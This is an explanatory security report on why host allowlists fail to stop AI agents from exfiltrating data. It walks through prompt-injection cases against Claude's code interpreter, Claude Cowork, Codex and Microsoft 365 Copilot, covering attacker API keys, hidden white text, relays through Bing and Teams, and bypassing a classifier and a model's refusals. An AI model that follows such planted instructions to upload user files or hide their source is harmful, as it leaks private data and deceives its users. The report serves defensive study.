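# Why host allowlists do not limit where an AI agent's data goes

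## What a host allowlist checks and what it leaves unchecked

A host allowlist, called a whitelist in older texts, lists the machines that a piece of software may contact over a network. Each entry is a machine name, such as api.example.com, and a filter blocks outgoing connections to any name not on the list. Network administrators have long used allowlists to keep compromised machines from sending data out, and the companies that sell AI agents now build them into their products for the same purpose.

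In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads files, runs commands, fetches web pages and calls other programs, choosing each step based on the text it has read so far. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on source code, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork works on office files. An agent is not much use without both private data and a network connection. To fix a bug, for example, it has to read the company's code and often download the libraries that the code depends on.

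A model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. Someone who can place text where the agent will read it can therefore try to give it orders, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. *Agent internet access*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, gives an example. A user asks Codex to fix an issue, which is a bug report that nearly anyone can file on a public project. The report includes a command, supposedly for reproducing the bug, that sends the attacker's server the latest saved change to the code. When Codex runs the command, it exfiltrates the data, which means it moves the data to someone who has no right to it.

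One remedy is to ask the user before each risky step, as Claude Code did at first. But according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Training the model to resist planted instructions works better. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, though attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5–6% of cases. Training helps little when the instruction arrives through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, it told Claude to read the cloud credentials on the machine and post them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. (Strictly, this was direct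 injection, since the user entered the text, but the data leaves by the same route.) Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by limiting which files the agent can open and blocking the outbound request regardless of the reason for it.

That control is usually an egress proxy, a program that receives all outbound traffic and permits or blocks each request. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the operating system lets sandboxed commands reach the network only through the proxy. The proxy compares the host name of each connection with the user's list. A tool that ignores the proxy cannot connect, even to an approved host. Codex's cloud version keeps the agent's network access off by default and lets the user switch it on for chosen domains. For the versions that run on the user's own machine, OpenAI calls the allowlist entries "destination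 rules".

Anthropic wrote in *Beyond permission prompts*, a post about the Claude Code sandbox, that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". But its current documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. Docker, whose own agent sandbox has the same kind of filter, explains that allowing github.com gives access to everything on it, including whatever its users have put there. The isolation therefore depends on who can read data once it reaches an approved host, which the host name does not determine.

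### One request, taken apart

Suppose an agent uploads a file to an invented storage service called Filebox. Stripped of a few technical lines, the request looks like this:

```
POST /v1/files?folder=reports
Host: api.filebox.example
Authorization: Bearer key-7731

Third-quarter customer list ...
```

The host, api.filebox.example, names the machine. The path, /v1/files, selects the function on that machine that stores files. The query string, which follows the question mark, holds extra settings. Headers carry information about the request, and one holds the key that identifies a Filebox account. The body is the file.

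Filebox will store the file in whichever account key-7731 belongs to. Changing the four digits in that header would send the file to a different customer, even with the same host, path, query string and body. Other services identify the recipient in other parts of the request. A code host typically puts the account in the path (code.example/alice/project), a mail service puts the address in the body, and a survey tool might put a form number in the query string. Some cloud storage services put the customer's name in the host, as in alice.storage.example. For those services, a host list can identify the recipient, but only if it uses the full hostname instead of the wildcard *.storage.example, which admits every customer.

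Stolen data can also travel in more than one of these parts. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are methods meant for fetching data, not submitting it. That restriction would block the upload above, but a GET request can still carry text in its path and query string. Whether an outsider can read that text depends on what the host does with it.

### What each checkpoint can read

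A host allowlist can be enforced at several points along a request's route. Some points expose much more of an encrypted request to inspection than others, but a typical rule compares similar information at each.

| Checkpoint | Parts it can read | Parts a typical list compares |
|---|---|---|
| DNS filter | Host | Host |
| Proxy without decryption | Host | Host |
| Decrypting proxy | Everything | Host, unless someone adds a further rule |
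| Browser enforcing CSP | Everything | Scheme, host, port, and sometimes path |

Before a program connects to a name, it normally looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. A DNS filter blocks lookups of names that are not on the allowlist. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that its DNS filter checks only the domain name and does not filter HTTPS or other application traffic. Such filters do help against exfiltration, because a lookup can itself carry data. In an example from AWS, an attacker who controls example.com can collect the words "sensitive-data" from a lookup of sensitive-data.example.com. An allowlist closes that channel, but the Filebox upload starts after the lookup, so its path, key and contents never pass through the filter. Barking Iguana's *How to Allowlist Egress by Hostname* points out that a program that already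 has the numeric address can skip the filter.

A proxy or firewall further along handles the connection itself. Most web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, which hides the path, query string, headers and body. The host normally stays visible because the program sends the host name unencrypted when it opens the connection, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). AWS's network firewall checks that field for HTTPS traffic and the Host header for unencrypted traffic. The Claude Code proxy also checks the requested host name and by default does not decrypt the traffic. For the Filebox upload, a proxy or firewall that doesn't decrypt traffic can read "api.filebox.example" and little else of use. The account key is encrypted, so no rule there could distinguish the company's account from a stranger's.

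A decrypting proxy can read the whole request by ending the agent's encrypted connection and opening a second one to the real host. The agent's machine must be set up to accept the proxy's certificate. Decryption alone does not change which requests a host allowlist permits, because the list still checks only the host. Checking anything else requires a different rule. AWS sells a filter that checks the full URL path, which requires decryption for HTTPS traffic, but the path identifies the account only on some services. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its proxy decrypt traffic, but Anthropic notes that the setting is for inserting credentials into requests and adds no content filtering. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic added a rule to a decrypting proxy, which now passes calls to the company's own API only if they carry the token issued to that session.

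The remaining checkpoint is the web browser, where this kind of list is called a Content Security Policy, or CSP. A website sends the policy along with its pages, and the browser blocks them from loading content from, or sending data to, sources the policy leaves out. Each line of the policy, called a directive, covers one kind of traffic: script-src lists where scripts may come from, img-src lists where images may come from, and connect-src lists the addresses with which scripts on the page may exchange data. The main aim is to limit the damage when an attacker injects a script into a page. But *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the web standards body W3C, also presents the policy as a way to reduce exfiltration by listing the servers with which a page may communicate. CSP is older than AI agents, and researchers have studied it at scale. In *CSP Is Dead, Long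 Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) noted that CSP relies on the listed domains serving only safe content, and found that most of the policies they collected did not meet this condition.

The browser builds the request, so it can read every part before encryption, but W3C's matching procedure compares only the scheme (http or https), the host, the port and, if the entry includes one, the path. It ignores the query string, as *csp host source*, a guide from the CSP tool vendor CentralCSP, explains. It also ignores the headers and body. After a redirect, it ignores the path too. W3C accepted this compromise because a malicious page could otherwise use blocked and permitted loads to work out where another site had sent its visitor. An entry for code.example/our-team/ therefore also admits code.example/someone-else/ if an approved address redirects there.

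### The condition a list has to meet

All this can be put more exactly. Let L be the list of approved hosts. For each host h, let P(h) be everyone who can read data sent to h, by whatever function of the host and under whatever account. Let T be the trusted recipients, meaning the people and organisations whom the data's owner is content to have read it. The list keeps the data among trusted recipients only if

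P(h₁) ∪ P(h₂) ∪ … ∪ P(hₙ) ⊆ T,

where h₁ to hₙ are the hosts in L. In words: everyone who can read data at any approved host must be someone the owner trusts.

This condition is necessary and sufficient for the filter to keep data from untrusted readers. The filter permits a request exactly when its host is in L. The path, the key and the other parts that the filter does not compare determine who can read the contents, but those readers are always a subset of P(h). If the condition holds, no permitted request can reach an untrusted reader, regardless of what the agent has been persuaded to do. If it fails, some approved host h has a possible reader outside T. By the definition of P(h), some request to h delivers data to that reader, and the filter permits it because h is in L.

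When an agent is doing its normal work, most of its requests to a popular service go to the right account. The worst case still matters because, under prompt injection, the attacker composes the request and will naturally write one that sends the data to an account the attacker controls. Where most requests go is therefore no guide to where an injected request will go.

The union lies inside T only if every P(h) does, so one bad entry breaks the condition, however many good entries there are. W3C observes something similar about CSP, where a policy limits exfiltration only as well as its loosest directive. If h lets anyone register, P(h) contains anyone who chooses to sign up, including the attacker. The attacker is not in T, so the condition fails regardless of who the attacker is or whether they have an account yet.

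The standard advice to approve only trusted hosts can leave this condition unmet. Docker tells users to allow only domains they trust with their data, and Anthropic makes users responsible for allowing only trusted domains. This is naturally read as advice to check whether the company behind the host is honest and competent. That check settles whether the operator belongs in T, but P(h) also contains everyone to whom the operator's service will show the data if a request directs the data to them. An honest storage company will deliver a file to a thief's account if the upload carries the thief's key, because the upload looks like a customer using the product.

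Anthropic, which used to think of its own allowlists as filters on destinations, now takes a related view and suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that opens up every function reachable through that domain. This fits with the description in terms of P(h), because working out P(h) requires listing everything the host can do with incoming data, identifying who can read each result, and combining the answers. This is a lot of work for a large service, and nothing in the allowlist shows that it is needed, since the list contains only names.

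### A list with three entries

Take an invented accounting firm with twelve staff. Its agent reads client ledgers and looks after the scripts that process them, and its list has three hosts: ledger.firm.example, a private server in the office; api.filebox.example, the storage service from above, where anyone with an email address can open an account; and code.example, a public code host from which the scripts fetch their libraries. The firm has contracts with the companies behind the last two and is content for them to hold its data. So

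T = {the twelve staff, Filebox's operator, the code host's operator}.

For the office server, an administrator creates every account by hand and the machine forwards nothing to anyone else. Hence

P(ledger.firm.example) = {the twelve staff},

which lies inside T. This entry is fine.

For the storage service,

P(api.filebox.example) = {Filebox's operator} ∪ {the twelve staff} ∪ {every other Filebox customer, present or future}.

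The last group is not in T. An attacker can exploit this by opening a free account, receiving key-9020, and sending the firm an invoice with a hidden instruction to back up the ledgers to Filebox using that key. If the agent complies, it sends the kind of request shown earlier, with the attacker's key in the header. A DNS filter, an SNI firewall and a decrypting proxy with a host rule would all let the request through because api.filebox.example is on the list. The checker identifies the host correctly, but the data still goes to the wrong recipient. AWS and Anthropic also warn about a different fault, in which a forged or misleading host name makes the checker misjudge which machine the traffic will reach. An outside party reported much the same attack as the Filebox one on Claude Cowork, with Anthropic's own interface as the approved host.

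For the code host,

P(code.example) = {the code host's operator} ∪ {anyone with a web browser},

because whatever a user publishes there is open to the world. This entry breaks the condition more thoroughly than Filebox does. The attacker does not even have to supply a key. If the firm's own account can post to public projects, a planted instruction can have the agent paste a ledger into a comment on one of them, and the attacker then reads the page like any other visitor. A rule that insisted on the firm's own key would have stopped the Filebox upload and would let this one pass. Package registries combine the two weaknesses. PromptArmor's *what domains should i add to my allowlist*, a guide from a security vendor, notes that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and that an injected instruction could have an agent publish private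 data there in a package the attacker can open.

If the firm removes only Filebox or only the code host from its list, the other still breaks the condition. Removing both would satisfy it, but the agent could no longer store files on those hosts or fetch libraries from them. The firm's list is not unusually careless. The preset of common domains that OpenAI offers Codex users includes github.com, gitlab.com, npmjs.com and azure.com, and a stranger can open an account on any of the four.

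## When the account decides who receives the data

In the Filebox example, the attacker needed only an account on an approved host. This is the simplest way to bypass a host allowlist, and it works against web pages as well as agents.

Services work out which account a request belongs to in two main ways. Some file the data under an identifier, a number or name written into the request, without checking who sent it. Others ask for a credential, such as an API key (a secret string that a program sends in place of a password), and file the data in the account that the credential opens, as Filebox did. Thieves have used the identifier method against online shops, and researchers have used the credential method against AI agents.

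### An identifier that anyone can write

Website owners use Google Analytics to learn how visitors use their pages. *Web skimming with Google Analytics*, from the security firm Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the set-up as of 2020. The owner adds tracking code to the site's pages, along with a tracking ID from their Analytics account. Each visitor's browser then sends reports to www.google-analytics.com, and the tracking ID in a report determines which Analytics account receives it. The ID can't be secret because every visitor's browser needs it. Nor does it authenticate the sender, since reports are meant to come from unknown visitors. A page may also carry several IDs that feed different accounts, so an extra ID doesn't by itself show that something is wrong.

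In June 2020 the web security firm PerimeterX, now part of HUMAN Security, showed what this means for Content Security Policy. *Exfiltrating User’s Private Data Using Google Analytics to Bypass CSP* (HUMAN Security, 2020) describes a test on Twitter's login page, whose policy allowed www.google-analytics.com. A short script running in the page waited for the visitor to leave, then sent Google what looked like a normal page-view report. The report carried PerimeterX's tracking ID, and the field for the visited page's address held the visitor's user name and password in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The login details then appeared in PerimeterX's Analytics account, listed as a page that someone had viewed.

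PerimeterX used a March 2020 scan by HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls the web and records how pages work, to see how many sites had left this route open. Of the top 3 million domains, about 210,000 (7%) used CSP, and 17,000 of those (8%) allowed google-analytics.com in some form. No other domain appeared in more policies. Most of the other sites with a policy used CSP for little more than switching connections to https or controlling how pages embed one another. The share allowing Google Analytics must have been considerably higher among sites that used CSP to limit where scripts could send data, but HUMAN Security's post doesn't give that figure or specify which directives the domain appeared in. A policy that allowed Google Analytics as a source of scripts but not as a place to send data would have blocked the demonstration. Such policies were probably rare, because they would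 also have stopped the site from collecting its own statistics.

Criminals had found the same route earlier. Sansec's *Digital skimmer runs entirely on Google, defeats CSP* (2020) describes a web skimming campaign, in which thieves plant code in online shops to copy what customers type at the checkout. Sansec, which sells security tools to such shops, had tracked the campaign since 17 March, eleven weeks before PerimeterX published its demonstration. The thieves had planted their script in several dozen shops. It created a hidden frame tied to an Analytics account they controlled, encrypted customers' card details, and sent them to Google as an Analytics "event", a type of record normally used for actions such as clicks. The thieves could then collect the details from their Analytics dashboard.

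Kaspersky announced its findings on 22 June, the same day as Sansec. It had found about two dozen infected shops in Europe and the Americas. According to Kaspersky's *Attackers have found a new way to steal online shoppers’ payment details* (2020), the attackers had registered for Analytics accounts and put those accounts' tracking code into the shops' pages. Both firms describe notes in clumsy English and a debugging switch with the same name and value. They were probably looking at the same malware, so it would be a mistake to add their counts together.

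Skimming scripts usually send stolen data to a server that the thieves run, sometimes under a name that resembles Google's, such as "google-anatytics". A host allowlist blocks the misspelled name but not the real service, which Securelist notes that administrators allow by adding *.google-analytics.com to their policies because they trust it. Sansec slightly overstates the problem when it calls CSP "practically worthless" on a site that already uses Google Analytics, since the policy still blocks lookalike names and every other unlisted server. But it barely hinders a thief who is willing to open an Analytics account. Neither firm reports how many of the infected shops had a CSP. The campaigns are good evidence that thieves send data through Google Analytics, but the evidence that CSP allows this comes from PerimeterX's demonstration and the text of the standard.

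### Why CSP cannot compare the tracking ID

A shop might want a CSP entry that allows reports to Google Analytics only if they carry the shop's own tracking ID. HUMAN Security shows such an entry, with the ID in the query string, and notes that it fails because CSP matching ignores query strings. In an example from the second version of W3C's CSP standard, an entry for example.com/file allows both example.com/file?key=value and example.com/file?key=notvalue.

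This goes back to October 2012, when a W3C group was working out how CSP entries should specify paths. The example in the mailing-list discussion was a young company that loads scripts from an analytics firm and has to choose between allowing one file and the whole directory. Mike West of Google, who was drafting the text, asked whether an entry ending in ?id=2 should match a request with another parameter before or after the id. Adam Barth (2012) replied that CSP should not support query strings, since specifying paths was most useful for restricting a page to a known-safe directory. Odin Hørthe Omdal of Opera had no objection. He noted that sites often change a script's query string only to make browsers fetch a fresh copy, and would presumably want to allow the script both before and after the change.

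These are good reasons if the concern is which files a page may load. A script with ?28 after its name and the same script with ?29 come from the same publisher, and the site owner trusts both or neither. But CSP uses the same matching procedure when a page sends data out. In that case, the query string may be the only part of the address that identifies the recipient, and a rule that ignores it allows every recipient on the host.

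A CSP that compared query strings would have solved only part of the problem. In the traffic that Kaspersky observed, the stolen data was in the query string. In PerimeterX's demonstration, however, both the tracking ID and the password were in the body of the request, which CSP also ignores. An attacker could try putting the shop's ID in the query string, to satisfy the policy, and their own ID in the body. This would work only if Google's server used the ID in the body, and a browser cannot determine which one the server uses.

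The researchers suggested that services put the account ID in the path or the host name, where a CSP entry can already distinguish one customer from another. Some services do this, including Firebase, a Google storage service that hosted several variants of the skimming code. Its addresses include the name of the customer's storage area in the path. A shop that keeps its own scripts there can therefore allow only its own area, apart from the exception for redirects. An entry for the whole host would also allow the thieves' area. An administrator still has to read the names carefully, because the attackers typically chose storage addresses resembling the name of the shop they were robbing, according to Sansec.

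### A credential that opens the account

Google Analytics has to accept reports from senders it can't identify. A company that stores files or runs a model for its customers needs to know whom to bill and whose files to show, so it asks for a credential. Anthropic's API, for example, required a key with every request, according to its October 2025 reference documentation, and each key was tied to one workspace, a separate area within a customer's account. Whoever supplied the key therefore also chose the workspace, whether or not they thought of the key as an address.

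According to Anthropic's *API overview*, some keys are no longer tied to a single workspace, and a program that uses one of them has to name the workspace in a separate header. Like the tracking ID, that header is an identifier, but it is much less dangerous because the key still determines the customer. Changing the header can at most move data between workspaces of the same organisation.

A credential keeps strangers from reading the account holder's files, but as the Filebox example showed, it doesn't protect the owner of data that an agent uploads under the wrong key.

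Supplying a key carries some risk for the attacker. The key must be included in the planted instructions, where the model may treat it as suspicious, and the vendor can trace it to a customer. Anyone who finds the key can also use it. According to Anthropic's *Files API* guide, any key with access to a workspace can reach all the files uploaded to it. A victim who discovered the planted text early enough could, in principle, use the attacker's key to list the stolen files and delete them, though the attacker may have read them by then.

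### The upload from Claude's code interpreter

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, turned this into an attack on an AI agent. The target was Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox on Anthropic's servers where Claude runs code it has written. Anthropic had recently given the sandbox network access, with a default setting called "Package managers only". The documentation described this setting as access to npm, its Python counterpart PyPI and similar services, so that Claude could install software.

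Rehberger looked up the approved domains behind the setting. The first entry on the short list was api.anthropic.com, which is the programming interface (API) of the company that makes the agent, not a package manager. Rehberger first thought of having Claude send private text to his own account as chat messages. He then found that the Files API, which stores whole files for later use, would work better.

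The demonstration began when a user asked Claude to summarise a document from the attacker, who had hidden instructions and their own API key in it. Following the instructions, Claude used its new ability to search past conversations to fetch the most recent one, and saved it as a file in the sandbox. It then ran a few lines of code that uploaded the file to api.anthropic.com, using Anthropic's software library and the attacker's key. The host was on the allowlist, so the network filter let the upload through, and the Files API stored the conversation in the workspace that the key belonged to. When Rehberger refreshed the file list in the attacker's account, he found the user's conversation there and could open it in a chat.

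Rehberger had more trouble with the model than with the network filter. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused for quite a while and seemed especially likely to refuse when the API key was in plain text. Disguising the key did not reliably help. He eventually got Claude to accept the instructions by mixing in a lot of harmless code, and he withheld the exact text. This fits the test results for trained resistance, in which a single attempt rarely succeeds but repeated attempts are more likely to. An attacker can keep rewriting the document and testing it on their own account until a version works, and the filter won't stop that version because it has no rule about keys.

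Rehberger cited documentation that limited each upload to 30 MB, and noted that an attacker could upload several files. The current guide allows 500 MB per file. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that network access was on by default only for certain plans, so not every Claude user was exposed. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic at first closed his report as out of scope and later reversed that decision, but the upload route was still open when Anthropic released its next agent product.

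### The same upload from a folder on the desktop

That product was Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the user's desktop. The user picks a folder whose files Claude may work on. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the folder held confidential property appraisals and loan estimates.

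The user then gave Cowork a Word document disguised as a Skill, a file of reusable instructions for Claude. People were already sharing such files online, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. This one contained extra text in 1-point white type on a white background, with the lines squeezed together, which made it almost impossible for a person to notice. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the Skill, Claude also read the hidden text. It contained instructions to upload the largest file Claude could find to the Files API, and it included the attacker's key. Claude ran the upload as a command, and Cowork did not ask the user to approve it.

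Anthropic's account of an outside report on Cowork closely matches this, although it does not name the reporter, and it adds what happened at the proxy. The proxy found the destination, api.anthropic.com, on its list and passed the request on. The file ended up in the attacker's account. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly", which is right in the narrow sense that the proxy enforced the rule it had.

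The attacker could now ask Claude about the loan estimate, which included financial figures and partial US social security numbers. According to the current Files API guide, users cannot download files they have uploaded. That restriction would not prevent this attack, because a prompt can refer to an uploaded file, and Claude will read the file and answer questions about it.

The two attacks differ mostly in how much the agent had to do beforehand. In the code interpreter attack, Claude had to find the private data in the user's chat history and write it to a file. Cowork users had already given the agent access to their files, so a single command was enough. They were also less likely to notice the attack as it happened. Anthropic's engineers accept that most Cowork users can't judge a command by reading it, yet Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate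 prompt injection. PromptArmor considered this advice unfair to non-programmers.

PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Opus 4.5 was also vulnerable. In a test with a different scenario, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Opus sent customer records to the attacker's account.

At the network check, both versions used the same host and storage function, with an attacker's key in the same place. PromptArmor presented its attack as an extension of Rehberger's. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it a "creative workaround" for the domain list. The creative part was hiding the text and getting the model to act on it. The upload followed the documentation, and any paying customer's program might send the same request.

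That resemblance also makes such a theft hard to trace. Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. Organisations can turn on an activity log that records each upload made with a Claude API key, but an upload made with the attacker's key would presumably appear in the log of the attacker's organisation, if anywhere. Each API reply includes the ID of the organisation that owns the key, so a proxy that decrypted the traffic could check that ID, but only after the file had arrived.

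The Google Analytics campaign took real customers' card details. Both Files API attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but they show that data can leave an agent's sandbox this way even with the vendor's default allowlist in force.

### What one entry grants

The Cowork incident is what led Anthropic to describe an allowlist entry as a capability grant. Allowing api.anthropic.com, the company wrote, had meant allowing file uploads to arbitrary Anthropic accounts. Two separate freedoms are packed into that. Let F be the set of functions that a host offers and A the set of accounts on it. A rule that checks only the host permits every pair in

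F × A,

that is, any function under any account. The administrator who adds a model vendor's API to a list usually has a single pair in mind, namely sending prompts from the company's own account.

F is larger than that. Anthropic's overview, as of October 2026, lists nine groups of functions on api.anthropic.com. The table below shows, for each group, whether data sent there with an attacker's key would later be available to the attacker. Only the answer for Files is based on a demonstrated attack. The others are inferred from what the functions do.

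| Function | What it does | Could the attacker read the data later? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Answers prompts | Not through any listed function, since the answer goes back to the sender |
| Message Batches | Answers large numbers of prompts with a delay | Yes, if the answers repeat the data |
| Token Counting | Measures the length of a prompt | No |
| Models | Lists the available models | No |
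| Files | Stores files | Yes |
| Skills | Stores custom skills for agents | Yes, in the text of a skill |
| Agents (beta) | Stores agent configurations | Yes, in the configuration |
| Sessions (beta) | Runs agents in cloud sandboxes | Yes, in the record of the session |
| Environments (beta) | Stores templates for those sandboxes | Probably, in the text of a template |

So an entry added to allow the first row also opens five or six places where an agent can leave data for a stranger. A single request can carry 32 MB to Messages, 256 MB to Message Batches and 500 MB to Files. The overview also mentions an Admin API and a function that issues access tokens, which are on the same host but outside the nine groups.

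Anthropic's statement that every reachable function is now an attack surface is slightly too broad when applied to exfiltration. Token Counting returns a number to the sender and, according to its description, leaves nothing that anyone else could read. The statement is still a sound starting assumption, because an administrator can't rule out a function before learning what it does with its input.

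Considering only functions can miss the problem, though. The thieves in the 2020 attacks needed just one function of Google Analytics, collecting reports, and the shops needed it too. An administrator who listed every capability behind www.google-analytics.com and removed the unnecessary ones would have kept that one. For these attacks, F was about as small as it could be, and the whole problem lay in A.

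The same distinction matters for a model API. A decrypting proxy that allowed only Messages on api.anthropic.com would have stopped both Files API uploads. It would still let an agent send prompts under an attacker's key, and the attacker could read them if the vendor ever gave customers access to their past prompts. A proxy could instead allow every function but only with the user's own credential, which is roughly how Anthropic repaired Cowork. A manipulated agent could still upload the loan estimate, but the file would go to the user's own workspace, where the attacker has no key. Restricting the account therefore protects the data better here than restricting the functions, as long as a reader needs access to the account to see the data. It helps much less when a function publishes what it receives or forwards it to another address.

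## When an approved host passes the data on, or holds it where others can read it

In both Files API attacks, the stolen data ended up in an account the attacker had opened on the approved host. An attacker doesn't need an account there if the host will send data to another server or publish it for any customer, including the victim.

### Redirects and relays

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which gives a different address to try. The program that sent the request, such as a browser or a download tool, then sends a second request itself. That request must also go through the egress proxy, which blocks it if the new host name isn't on the list. Browsers apply CSP to redirects in the same way. In an example from W3C, a page may load images only from example.com, and example.com redirects an image request to a login service on another host. The browser blocks the second request.

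In February 2014 Egor Homakov, who had found a privacy problem in how CSP treats redirects, suggested dropping this second check. He argued that the browser should trust any address a trusted host redirects to, since anyone able to fake the redirect could fake the host's whole reply. West (2014) replied that some services have open redirects, which send visitors to whatever address the request contains, and that others run link shorteners on the same host as their content. An attacker can use either without faking anything. Under Homakov's suggestion, one open redirect on an approved host would have let a page send data to any server.

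A relay avoids the second check because the approved host makes the onward request itself. Many ordinary features work this way. A chat service that previews links has to fetch the linked page, an image proxy fetches pictures from other sites for the reader, and a storage service may import files from a web address. To steal data through such a feature, an attacker gets the agent to put the private text into an address on the attacker's server and give that address to the approved host. The host then requests the address, and the text appears in the server's log whether the server replies with a picture, an error or nothing.

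Only the request to the approved host passes through the checkpoint. The host makes the onward request from its operator's data centre, where the customer's filter has no effect. In the notation used earlier, if the host has even one function that fetches any address, P(h) includes everyone who can run a web server.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint sites. Only employees can use it, but it also reads emails that anyone can send them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, used this vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) to get data out.

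The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch emails containing instructions for the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioning AI. The email was long and repeated its instructions under headings on common office topics, such as new employees and leave of absence. This made Copilot more likely to retrieve it, whatever the employee asked about.

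When the employee later asked Copilot a question on one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The instructions in the email told Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address in its answer. They also told it not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so the answer didn't show where the instructions had come from.

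Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only those written in the most common notation of Markdown, the simple markup that chat programs turn into formatted text. Markdown also allows the address on a separate line, and Copilot left those links in. A user would still have had to click a link, so Aim Labs had Copilot produce an image instead. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, which made EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack.

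The browser then blocked the image because the Copilot page's CSP listed the hosts that images could come from, and the attacker's server was not among them. The list, which Ravia reproduces, has 29 distinct entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs searched the listed domains for one that would fetch an outside address. A redirect would not have been enough, because under W3C's rules a browser loading an image checks the policy at each redirect, so it would have stopped before reaching the attacker's server. Ravia says instead that the browser does not follow redirects when loading an image, but W3C's rules say that it does.

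The first relay was SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company sites and shared files. One of its functions fetches content from another address so that a site can embed it. The address used in the attack began with the name of the attacker's own tenant, and the policy allowed that address because *.sharepoint.com, which covers every customer, was on its list. An entry for the victim company's subdomain alone would have blocked it. Ravia doesn't discuss whether the same function on the company's own SharePoint site would have worked. The version Aim Labs found works only if the employee first accepts an invitation to the attacker's site.

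*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, describes a Teams preview service that fetches any address it receives. The allowlist included `*.teams.microsoft.com`, so the attack made Copilot's answer include an image whose address pointed to that service. Inside that address was a second one, which pointed to the attacker's server and carried the stolen text. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested the second address from the attacker's server, which logged the text.

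The browser treated this as a request for an image from an approved Microsoft host. The attacker's address was in the query string, which CSP ignores, as it did with the tracking IDs in the Google Analytics attacks. Reddy and Gujral write that the attacker would see a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's internet address. Only the first fits the rest of their account, because the policy would have blocked the victim's browser from contacting the attacker directly.

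Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, partial repairs followed in April and Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. It was rated critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to Microsoft, nobody had used the flaw in a real attack and users didn't need to do anything. Microsoft, not the customer, wrote the list of image hosts, and as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

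### SearchLeak

The list that Ravia reproduced also included *.bing.com. A year later, researchers at the security firm Varonis used that entry to get data out of the same product. Their *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's search page, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The page accepts a search query in its URL, and Copilot treated the query as instructions, so an attacker could send an employee a genuine Microsoft link that contained a prompt. If the employee clicked it, Copilot searched their mailbox and put an email's title into the address of an image.

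Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image markup into plain text once Copilot had finished an answer. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The policy allowed the request because the image address pointed to Bing's search-by-image function. That function takes the address of a picture, and Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. Here the address was on the attacker's server and contained the email's subject line, so Bing's request sent the subject line to the attacker. Varonis notes that subject lines often contain security codes.

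Bing has to fetch an image from its web address to search by it, and this did no harm until another Microsoft product relied on *.bing.com as a safe place to load images from. Varonis classes the Bing step as server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to make requests on an attacker's behalf. That name makes the step sound like a fault in Bing.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers. It rated the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News (2026). The scores may be lower partly because SearchLeak, unlike EchoLeak, needed a click. Varonis presented its attack as a proof of concept and did not report seeing anyone use it.

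Varonis advises security teams to review every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. A checker could also apply the allowlist to the address the relay is asked to fetch. CSP can't do this because it ignores query strings, but a decrypting proxy could if it had rules for finding and decoding the address in requests to each relay. Even then, the address could be an open redirect on an approved host, and a relay that follows redirects would continue to the attacker's server. The proxy could block that request if it came from the agent, but it doesn't see requests the relay makes.

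### Pages that anyone can read

An approved host can also expose data by storing it where an attacker can read it, as in the earlier example of a ledger pasted into a public comment. The planted instruction can name a page the attacker is watching, or tell the agent to include an unusual word the attacker can search for later. To the checkpoint, this is an upload to an approved host, and even a decrypting proxy would find the user's own credential on it.

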